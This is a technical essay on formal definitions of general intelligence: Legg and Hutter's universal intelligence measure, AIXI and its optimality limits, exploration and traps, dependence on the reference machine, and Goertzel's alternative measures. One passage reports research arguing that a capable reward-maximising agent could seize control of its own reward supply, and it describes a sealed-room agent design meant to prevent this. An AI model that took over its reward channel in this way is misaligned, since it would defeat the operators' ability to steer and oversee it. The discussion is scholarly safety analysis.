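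Υ measures only an agent's results, not how the agent gets them. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. The definition also has no separate training phase. Every environment begins with an empty history, and anything the agent learned earlier is part of the function π. A high Υ therefore shows that an agent copes with many environments, but not how much of that came from inference and how much from knowledge it already had.

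### AIXI

AIXI extends memory and planning as far as they can go. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts with an agent that knows its environment's probabilities and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. He then replaces the known environment with ξ, a mixture of all computable environments that gives less weight to those with longer programs.

Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action, and *e* a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. AIXI takes the action with the largest *Q*(*h*, *a*), where

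*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σₑ ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × (*r* + maxₐ′ *Q*(*hae*, *a*′)).

For each percept that might follow the action, AIXI adds the reward the percept brings to the most it could expect to earn afterwards, then weights the total by the percept's probability. The sum of these weighted totals is *Q*, the action's value. AIXI calculates the later earnings by applying the same rule to each longer history *hae*, up to the last cycle of its lifetime, after which *Q* is zero. The agent controls its actions but not its percepts, so the formula takes a maximum over actions and an average over percepts.

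The probabilities ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) come from Solomonoff induction, extended to include actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares this part of the agent to an ideal scientist.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Suppose it has three pulls left on a machine with two levers, and the left lever always gives a reward of 0.1. Two programs fit the history. In the shorter one, the right lever gives nothing, and in the other, which is two bits longer, it gives 0.3 every time. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. A single pull of the right lever gives only 0.06 on average, less than the left. But three pulls of the left lever give 0.30 in total, whereas starting with the right lever gives 0.34 on average, because the total is 0.9 if the right lever gives a reward and 0.2 if it doesn't and AIXI switches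 to the left. AIXI would therefore pull the right lever first. Genewein and colleagues note that it explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

The proof takes one line in Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ) = *V*(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) μ.

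A lottery can illustrate why this holds. It draws each environment with a probability equal to its weight and places the agent there without revealing which one was drawn. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the lottery sometimes draws nothing and the agent gets no reward.) One way to calculate the agent's average total reward is to multiply its value in each environment by that environment's weight and add the results, which gives Υ. Another is to treat the lottery and the environments together as one large environment, ξ, and calculate the agent's value there. Both methods add up the same rewards with the same probabilities, so they agree. AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest value in ξ, so no agent has a higher Υ.

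The proof assumes that AIXI and the measure use the same environments and weights, which is only roughly true of the published definitions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI's mixture has to include programs that at some point stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can exclude them all. Some researchers interpret the probability lost to these programs as the agent's chance of dying. The measure uses Legg and Hutter's class *E*, which has no such programs.

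It also assumes that a best agent exists, which the limit on total reward does not guarantee. For example, a button might work only once and, if the agent presses it in cycle *k*, give a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/*k*. Waiting another cycle always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so every strategy is worse than some other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids this problem by going back to discounting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factors have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts, then every environment has an optimal agent, and so does the mixture. Several agents may be optimal for the mixture, and any of them counts as AIXI.

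### Four readings of "capable of achieving any computable reward"

Chace's phrase could mean at least four things, and AIXI does not satisfy all of them. The coin game with halving payments shows how they differ.

On the strictest reading, the agent does as well as possible from the first step in every environment. That means always guessing 1 with fair coins and always guessing 2 with the weighted ones, but the agent must make its first guess before seeing any coins. If it guesses 1, it loses 0.16 in the weighted game, and if it guesses 2, it loses 0.125 in the fair one. So no agent can be perfect in both, however much computing power it has.

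A more lenient reading allows the agent time to learn and requires only that it eventually does as well as possible in every environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) defines a universal agent as one that, given enough time, can match or surpass any other policy in all computable environments. An agent that counts heads meets this standard in both coin games. Hutter also considers a weaker version, which requires the agent's share of wrong decisions to shrink to zero and judges each decision from the situation the agent is already in. By that standard, an agent whose first action trapped it forever in a place without rewards has made only one mistake, because none of its later actions can change its rewards. Researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports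 that this is false in general.

The third reading requires the best weighted average over all environments, and AIXI meets it by construction. If the two coin games were the only environments, an agent of this kind would first guess 1 if the weighted coins had less than about 44% of the weight, and 2 if they had more. It would accept a loss in one game for a larger expected gain in the other. Hutter compares this to the standard Bayesian solution for gambling on slot machines with unknown odds, which is widely called optimal because it maximises expected winnings given a stated prior. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, so anyone who rejects the weights has no reason to accept it as the best agent. Goertzel's claim that Hutter showed a truly general intelligence to be possible in theory has mathematical support in this sense.

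Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, suggest a fourth reading. They want an AGI that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards any particular one. "Solvable" excludes tasks that nobody could do. The operators steer the agent by rewarding it for doing the task, and have to make sure that nothing else would get it more reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI fails this requirement, because a capable enough agent could get more reward by seizing control of the reward supply. In the coin game, it would empty the till instead of guessing. That would not lower its Υ, because the till is part of the environment and Υ counts reward however the agent gets it.

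"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proposes a different agent, BoMAI, which works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the world outside. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to run. The paper's goal is an agent for any solvable task, but its theorem guarantees only that the agent will match a human.

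## Whether any agent could be infinitely general

No agent can do as well as possible in every computable environment from its first step. The coin games were examples with small losses, but an agent can also lose all reward. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, before it has observed anything. In one environment, going right leads to rewards that add up to 1, while going left ends all reward for good. In the other, the two directions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it has moved, and by then it may be unable to get any reward. If it goes right with probability *p*, its expected total reward is *p* in the first environment and 1 − *p* in the second. These add up to 1, so every agent expects 0.5 or less in at least one environment, although an agent that knew which way to go would get 1.

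The problem gets worse with several forks in a row. Suppose there are ten, each with one safe direction, and the only reward comes at the end. There are 1,024 such environments, one for each pattern of safe directions. An agent's chances of getting through all ten forks total at most 1 across these environments, so in at least one of them its chance is no better than 1 in 1,024.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) measures the harm done by traps as *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best-informed strategy. A trapped agent loses more at every step, so in the worst case regret grows in proportion to time. The paper's proof that regret per step shrinks to zero requires mistakes to be recoverable, meaning that an agent that behaved as badly as possible for a long time and then switched to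 the best strategy would do nearly as well from then on as if it had followed that strategy all along. Many computable environments, including the fork, do not meet this condition.

### The diagonal argument

A more lenient standard gives the agent time to learn and judges only its eventual performance. Every program still fails this standard somewhere. Legg (2006) explains why in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* for programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. For any such predictor, there is a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after reading the symbols before it. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, yet the sequence is computable, because adding a little code to the predictor to reverse its guesses produces a program that generates the sequence.

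For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. The procedure then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the procedure would produce a different sequence to defeat that one. Guessing at random does not help much either, because the procedure can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one down. The predictor then does no better than chance.

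Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, apply the same construction to agents. Their environment contains a copy of the agent's program. At each step it gives a reward of 1 if the agent does something other than what the program prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The agent always follows its program, so it never gets a reward, while an agent that always did the opposite would get 1 at every step. So no deterministic program can achieve the best available reward in every computable environment, even eventually and on average. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to truly random numbers could, but thought it unlikely.

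They do not think this needs to worry people who build AI. The environment that defeats an agent is about as complex as the agent itself, and real environments do not generally seem to be designed to defeat a particular agent. They make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, since these could lead to an arms race in complexity.

### How complex a general predictor must be

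Since no program can predict every computable sequence, Legg asks whether one could predict all the simple ones. He assumes unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. But Legg proves that a predictor able to learn *every* sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. By the diagonal argument, every predictor has a sequence it cannot learn that is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than *n* bits, that sequence would have a complexity below *n* bits, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor can learn all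 such sequences.

Predictors of roughly this size exist. Legg's example contains the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce symbols forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then predicts with one that matches the data. The number takes up most of the predictor's length, and no general method can calculate it, so somebody would have to supply it.

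Legg also shows that we cannot prove which predictors are very powerful. In any consistent formal system that can express such claims, once *n* is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of up to *n* bits, even though such predictors exist. If such proofs existed for large *n*, a short program could search through proofs and print the first predictor proved to learn these sequences. The program would need little more than the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the previous theorem that such a predictor has no description much shorter than *n* bits. Legg estimates that the limit for reasonable systems is around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text.

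He concludes that there is no elegant, highly general theory of prediction that a computer could carry out, and that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The conclusion also applies to agents, because an agent must predict which actions will bring rewards.

Another of Legg's results suggests that one simple master algorithm could still be enough for practical purposes, despite this limit. He describes a short program that, after seeing *n* symbols, runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and predicts the next symbol with the first one whose output matches those seen so far. It eventually learns every sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute for all large enough *n*. For 300 symbols, that allows about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require complex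 predictors are therefore ones that nobody could generate in practice.

A simple algorithm for predicting every sequence of practical interest exists, but it is far too slow to use. It might need about 10¹⁸¹ steps to predict the 301st symbol. Legg's theorems don't settle whether a simple algorithm could be both very general and fast. He suggests limiting the computing time of both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns, but warns that this is much harder to analyse.

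### Why AIXI escapes the diagonal argument

An environment has to calculate what an agent will do in order to contradict it at every step. No program can calculate what AIXI will do, so the construction does not produce a computable environment that defeats it. The same is true of Solomonoff's method of prediction, which makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence. Every computable predictor is wrong at every step on at least one computable sequence, so any predictor as general as Solomonoff's must be uncomputable.

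In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent should at least be *limit computable*, meaning that some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though it may never be able to detect that it has. AIXI is not limit computable, but they construct a version that is and that earns almost as much expected reward. An environment could not reliably contradict such an agent, because the environment could never detect when the agent's answer was final.

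Hutter also proposed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*. It is limited to programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle, and it uses formal proofs to select which of them to use. There are about 2^*l* programs up to that length, so running all of them takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle. If *l* is 100, that is about 10³⁰ × *t* steps. Because AIXI*tl* is computable, the diagonal argument applies to it.

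### Why AIXI stops exploring

The conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment failed for a different reason. As Lattimore and Hutter report, Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, and that every agent that relies on Bayes' rule and a fixed prior has the same problem. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

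A variation on the machine with two levers shows how this can happen. The left lever again gives 0.1 and the right one either nothing or 0.3, but the agent now assigns 0.3 a probability of 2% instead of 20%. If it discounts each step by a factor of 0.95, pulling the left lever forever is worth 2.00. Trying the right lever once and then using the better one is worth 1.98, so the agent pulls the left lever. This gives 0.1 under both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at 98% and 2%, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the right lever does give 0.3, the agent will never discover this and will earn a third of what it could have earned.

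The agent calculated correctly at every step. Exploring had a lower expected reward under its prior than not exploring. AIXI maximises a weighted average of reward across environments, which does not require it to explore for the sake of the few environments where exploring would bring more reward. AIXI can therefore have the highest universal intelligence and still fail permanently in a simple environment.

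### Agents that never stop exploring

An agent that has to do well eventually in every environment must keep exploring, but exploring means giving up reward. Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with two actions, up and down, to show that no deterministic agent can fully resolve this conflict. Up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives none, so to become optimal, an agent must eventually stop trying long runs of down. But another computable environment is identical until the agent has stopped. After that, a long enough run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down, which the agent never discovers. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a run of six, the unlocking strategy averages 0.74 per step, with early steps weighted more, against 0.50 for always choosing up.

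This environment needs only a number, the step after which the agent makes no more long runs. It does not need a copy of the agent's program, as the environment in the diagonal argument does, so this argument also applies to uncomputable agents.

Lattimore and Hutter then relax the standard and require only that the agent's average shortfall shrink to zero, so it can keep making bad mistakes if they become rare. They construct an agent that meets this *weak* standard in all deterministic computable environments, if it discounts the future by a constant factor. The agent has a list of these environments and normally does what would be best in the first one that fits its history. At each step *n*, it also starts a burst of random actions, about log *n* steps long, with probability 1/*n*. The bursts become rarer and longer, but new ones always occur. The agent is uncomputable, as the diagonal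 argument shows it must be.

The result depends on how the agent values the future. No agent meets even the weak standard if it looks further ahead in proportion to its age, because it would repeatedly have to spend as long exploring as it has already lived. Lattimore and Hutter add that if total reward is capped at 1 and not discounted, their positive result also fails, but their negative results still hold. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence uses that rule.

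Later agents use randomness to do better. Leike and colleagues studied *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. They proved that the agent's expected shortfall shrinks to zero in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The agent can still make bad mistakes infinitely often, but their probability shrinks to zero.

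In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) went further with an agent called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". In every computable environment, the shortfall itself shrinks to zero with probability 1, as long as Inq doesn't become more and more far-sighted. Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to follow it. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration fades away, but only after it has learned enough to predict what any course of action would lead to. No computer can run Inq exactly, because it starts by treating every computable environment as possible.

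This is the closest anyone has come to an agent that eventually does as well as possible everywhere, but "as well as possible" is a weak requirement when there are traps. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), such an agent will eventually perform optimally "from its position". Once an agent is trapped at the fork, anything it does therefore counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them all, because any of them might contain treasure.

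An agent that explores everything can also lose a lot of reward in environments without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines on which one known arm always pays slightly less than 1, while a different arm on each machine pays exactly 1 and the rest pay nothing. If there are 100 possible machines and the known arm pays 0.99, an agent that keeps pulling that arm loses 1 unit of reward in 100 pulls. Thompson sampling loses about 50, because it tries half the other arms on average before it finds the best one. An agent that will eventually be optimal everywhere may therefore do much worse on average than one that settles for a good option. Eventual optimality everywhere and high average reward are different ideals, and "infinitely general" could mean either.

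### An agent outside its own world

The discussion so far has treated the agent as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect to be part of the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can change AIXI's policy. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and its computations depend on the same physics as everything else. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI's uncomputability, which excludes other AIXIs from its hypotheses, also prevents it from considering itself part of its environment.

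One obvious remedy is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts, as if one program produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI" and prove that, for some sequences of actions, its predictions never become reliably correct, even in a very simple environment where the reward always equals the action. But these sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would fail in practice. They also show that rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments.

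They prefer a solution that uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device themselves. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. AIXI-like agents with access to the oracle can include themselves and one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for any finite set of output symbols. The reflective version of AIXI is therefore, surprisingly, easier to approximate than the original. Wyeth and Hutter say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation,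 so it is unclear how it would handle a chance to improve its own program.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent also predicts its own actions, which can change what it does. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that treats itself as separate from the world will betray its copy. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and therefore cooperates. Occam's razor favours this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

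Genewein and colleagues cite this work as addressing AIXI's inability to represent itself or others like it. The work does show that a universal agent can consistently be part of its own world, but it does so by adding an oracle to the agent's hypotheses. None of these agents could run on a real computer, where a physical agent's place in the world matters most.

### Whether the ideal is useful as a limit

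Genewein and colleagues think AIXI can be useful even if nobody builds it. They regard it as the upper end of a continuous scale of intelligence that also includes real systems. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for a modern combustion engine. They accept that a more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may outperform AIXI on a given set of tests. But as the set becomes broader, AIXI must eventually do better, given the same training data. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, although the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

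Kaarel Hänni, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *general intelligence is not that definite* that the existence of neat uncomputable ideals such as AIXI does not make a "computable approximation" of them a definite thing. Hänni compares this to calling a theorem an approximate grand formula for mathematics. Describing a mathematician as approximating a search through all possible proofs leaves out nearly everything about how mathematicians think, such as the concepts and tricks they have collected. Similarly, a practical compression program uses a finite number of ideas, a vanishingly small share of those that perfect compression would use. "Approximate universal prediction" of the weather might even consist of a species evolving, inventing language and physics, and building computers to run weather simulations.

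Legg's theorem supports Hänni here. A predictor that can learn all sequences of up to a million bits must itself contain about a million bits, and we can't learn what they are from AIXI's short formula. Hänni argues that a system with a fixed structure will either need more computation than would fit in our galaxy to make any progress, or develop so much new structure that its starting point no longer explains how it works. Legg's short but very slow program is consistent with this argument. It has a simple, fixed structure and learns everything of practical interest, but it needs 10¹⁸¹ steps for one prediction, which clearly puts it in the first group.

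The comparison with thermodynamics also makes AIXI look more useful as a benchmark than it is. An engineer can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and measure how far the engine falls short. By contrast, nobody can compute the exact universal intelligence of AIXI or of the systems below it, and the scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

Hänni allows that comparisons with uncomputable ideals are sometimes appropriate, accepts a loose scale of intelligence, and admits to having trouble explaining why being good at one thing tends to go with being good at others. Hänni also thinks that one threshold, the point at which an AI is smarter than humanity, deserves a great deal of attention. Hänni's argument is strongest against treating general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks, with AIXI as the perfect example. It is much weaker against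 Goertzel's view that generality is a matter of degree, since one machine can infer further beyond its training data than another even if neither works anything like AIXI.

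## Comparing agents that are only partly general

Every agent that anyone could build succeeds in some environments and fails in others. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, trace this to physical limits on how much information a system can process with a given amount of space, time and energy.

Ranking partly general agents therefore requires deciding how much each environment counts. Universal intelligence weights environments by program length, so the ranking depends on the reference machine. The specialist and the generalist scored 0.001 and 0.091 in three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Suppose that on another machine the same environments take 10, 5 and 3 bits, perhaps because it has a built-in command for the environment in which the specialist is perfect. The specialist then scores 1/8, or 0.125, and the generalist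 scores 0.6/1,024 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/8, or about 0.029, so their order reverses even though neither agent behaves differently.

### How much a change of machine can alter

Theorists usually treat the choice of universal machine as unimportant because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, the theorems they prove hold on every such machine. If the program that translates between two machines takes at most *c* bits in either direction, switching machines changes complexities by at most *c* bits and weights by at most a factor of 2^*c*.

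This guarantees very little about rankings. In the three environments, *c* is at least 7, so a change of machine can multiply or divide a weight by 128. On the original machine, the generalist's advantages in two environments are worth 0.0906 and the specialist's advantage in the third is worth 0.0009, a ratio of about 100. A change of machine could divide the generalist's advantages by 128 and multiply the specialist's by 128, so the generalist's lead would be safe only if the ratio were above 128², or 16,384. Even a compact translation program takes hundreds of bits, and with 200 bits the ratio would have to exceed 2⁴⁰⁰.

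Goertzel and Monroe make a similar point informally. They write that the details of a complexity measure stop mattering "in the large", but that real intelligence always deals with the medium scale. They add that much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language for modelling reality, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure requires choosing that language in advance.

### The dogmatic prior

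The choice of machine affects AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. Solomonoff's method of prediction recovers from a bad machine, because every wrong prediction reduces the weight of the programs that made it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI may never recover, because it gets no evidence about actions it doesn't take. They construct a *dogmatic prior* as follows:

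1. Choose any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts, as long as the agent follows this policy. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no reward from then on.
3. Make a new mixture of this environment and ξ, in which ξ has only ε times the weight of the dogmatic environment, where ε is a small number.

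If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts 99% sure that deviating will end all future reward. Suppose the left lever gives 0.1 every time and the right lever would give 1. While AIXI pulls the left lever, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes the 99%. The expected value of pulling the right lever is at most 1% of the maximum, compared with about 10% for the left. AIXI therefore pulls the left lever forever and gets a tenth of the reward it could.

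The agent with two levers in the previous section also stopped exploring, but only because the odds on the other lever were poor. A dogmatic prior stops an agent from exploring however good the alternatives are. AIXI abandons the policy only if it expects almost no reward from it. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI could get one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

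The policy in step 1 can be one of the least intelligent according to Υ. AIXI will then imitate it and score arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is slightly above zero because some environments reward every agent. Leike and Hutter also get this result by keeping AIXI as it is and changing the machine used for the measure. For example, if 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action ends all reward and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

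Similarly, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI.

Their proofs show that a machine can be universal and still be unsuitable, and that a high score means little unless one knows which machine produced the weights. They don't show that AIXI would misbehave on an ordinary machine, because the machines they use were designed to produce bad results.

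### Why no agent is at least as good everywhere

One could try to avoid weights by comparing agents in each environment separately. Agent A would rank above agent B if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent ranks above it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever machine is used to define it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every other agent is Pareto optimal too, so this criterion can't rank agents.

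The proof uses "buddy environments", each of which favours a particular agent. For example, the agent that always guesses 1 in the coin game and the agent that counts heads both guess 1 in the first round. If two heads come up, the counting agent switches to 2. In one computable environment, the first round always shows two heads, after which a guess of 1 brings the maximum reward forever and any other guess brings nothing. The agent that always guesses 1 does better in this environment, but the counting agent does better if a guess of 2 brings the reward instead.

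Such a pair of environments exists for any two agents that would act differently after some shared history. Each environment can be specified by that history and one action, so it is computable even if the agents are not. Comparing agents environment by environment therefore cannot rank any two such agents. Leike and Hutter note that the buddy environments have finitely many states, so the result also holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

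Accepting only rankings that hold on every machine doesn't work either. For any two agents A and B that can behave differently, one machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment that favours A, and another to an environment that favours B, so no ranking of the two holds on both machines.

### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their bad priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define one using a random walk from machine to machine, in which the chance of each step depended on how short a program one machine needs to imitate the next. He hoped to measure how natural each machine was by the share of the walk spent there in the long run, but no stable set of shares exists.

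Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from some trusted machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. Judging by their own figures, this test would also seem to accept dogmatic machines. With ε at 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The program for translating in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and a simple policy, such as always pulling the left lever, adds very little to its length.

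*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) averages over all universal machines instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to machines that predicted the data well. But Young proves that varying the initial weights produces exactly the class of Solomonoff priors, so choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing a machine. The method helps with prediction from a set of training examples, because its average excess error shrinks to zero as the set grows. It would not help a dogmatic agent, because the agent's data fit the dogmatic environment and the ordinary mixture equally well.

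*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one they choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in their preferred languages and use interpreters to translate them. The paper argues that the choice of machine then matters little, provided the machine keeps certain constants small. This is reasonable for bounds on prediction errors, which is where the paper uses it. Agreeing on a machine would also produce a definite ranking of agents, but people who agreed on a different machine might get the opposite ranking.

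### Goertzel's alternatives

Goertzel makes the weights an explicit part of the definition. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) defines general intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) presents two measures meant for agents that combine some universality with some specialisation, such as humans and practical AI systems.

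The *pragmatic general intelligence* of agent π is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(*g*, μ) τ(*g*, μ, *T*) *V*(π, μ, *g*, *T*),

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals *g* and time intervals *T*. The weight of an environment is ν(μ), and γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if *T* is a sensible period over which to judge the goal and 0 if it is not. *V* is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that period. Legg and Hutter include the goal in the environment, whereas Goertzel's version can keep one environment and give some goals in it more weight than others.

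Anyone who uses this measure has to state what they care about. Suppose each of the three environments has a single goal, and the two in which the specialist fails have equal weight. The specialist then ranks above the generalist if its own environment has more than about 38% of the total weight. People who agree about what both agents can do may still disagree about how much weight that environment should have.

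Goertzel has also proposed a weighting for minds like ours, the "embodied communication prior", which favors what is useful for communicating in a shared physical setting. Goertzel and Monroe describe human intelligence as having evolved largely because people needed to communicate in this way. The prior is a substantive claim about which environments matter to humans, so it is not a neutral way to compare humans with other minds.

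The *efficient pragmatic general intelligence* also takes account of computing resources:

Π_E(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(*g*, μ) τ(*g*, μ, *T*) η(*Q*) *V*(π, μ, *g*, *T*) / *Q*.

Here *Q* is a single number combining the time, memory, energy and other resources the agent uses, and η(*Q*) is the probability that it uses that amount for the goal in question. AIXI would score zero because it needs infinite computation.

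Dividing by *Q* strongly favours agents that use little computing. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, an agent that always guesses 1 earns 32 cents a round, while one that counts heads eventually earns 64. If the first uses one unit of computing per round and the second uses ten, they score 0.32 and 0.064, so the agent that learned nothing scores five times higher. Goertzel later suggested an alternative that treats time, memory and energy as separate quantities to minimise, alongside the agent's other goals. This avoids the division, but if one agent achieves more and another uses less energy, neither ranks above the other.

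### Breadth without competence

Both of these measures can give a high score to an agent that is excellent at a few heavily weighted tasks. Goertzel therefore defined a separate degree of generality, *intellectual breadth*. For each combination of environment, goal and time interval, one multiplies the agent's efficiency, *V*/*Q*, by the weight of that combination. Dividing the results by their total gives shares *p* that add up to 1. The agent's breadth is the entropy of these shares,

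*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

which is highest when the agent's competence is spread evenly.

If the three environments have equal weights and the specialist and the generalist use equal resources, the specialist's breadth is 0 because all of its competence is in one environment. The generalist's values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 become shares of 50%, 42% and 8%, which give a breadth of 1.33 bits. The maximum for three environments is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

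The generalist's breadth is 0.67 bits with the original reference machine's weights and 1.11 bits with the other machine's. The specialist's breadth is 0 with both, so the generalist ranks higher either way. The ranking could change for agents whose abilities overlap more.

An agent that earned 0.01 in each environment would reach the maximum breadth of 1.58 bits, although it could do almost nothing. If the generalist improved from 0.6 to 1 in one environment and stayed the same in the others, its breadth would fall to 1.20 bits. Breadth therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of competence. Even with both measures, two agents cannot be ranked if one is broader and the other more competent. A chess program and a translation program rank equally on breadth if each can do only one thing.

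### Whether resources belong in the definition

Legg and Hutter aim to define machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense", and they leave computing resources out of the definition. Their formula depends only on the rewards an agent receives. In their framework, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long the agent takes to choose. One advantage is that a program's score doesn't rise when it runs on a faster or more energy-efficient computer, as it would if the formula penalised time or energy use.

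Others consider efficiency part of intelligence. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", according to an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry edited by plex (2022). On this view, a system that tries every possibility until something works is not very intelligent, even if it always succeeds eventually. Chollet also includes efficiency in his measure, but in terms of experience and built-in knowledge instead of computation.

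Whether a definition should take resources into account depends on its purpose. An upper limit such as the infinitely general agent has to ignore them, because any finite cap would exclude it. But a ranking of machines that people can build must account for resources. Without some penalty for time, Legg's short but impossibly slow prediction program would probably outrank every predictor now in use.

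Another option is to set a deadline instead of dividing by the computation used. If every agent had one second per action, and a late action counted as no action, Legg's program would earn almost no reward. The coin-counting agent would beat the fixed rule on weighted coins, since both can easily answer in a second. Somebody would still have to choose the deadline, and a different deadline could change the ranking.

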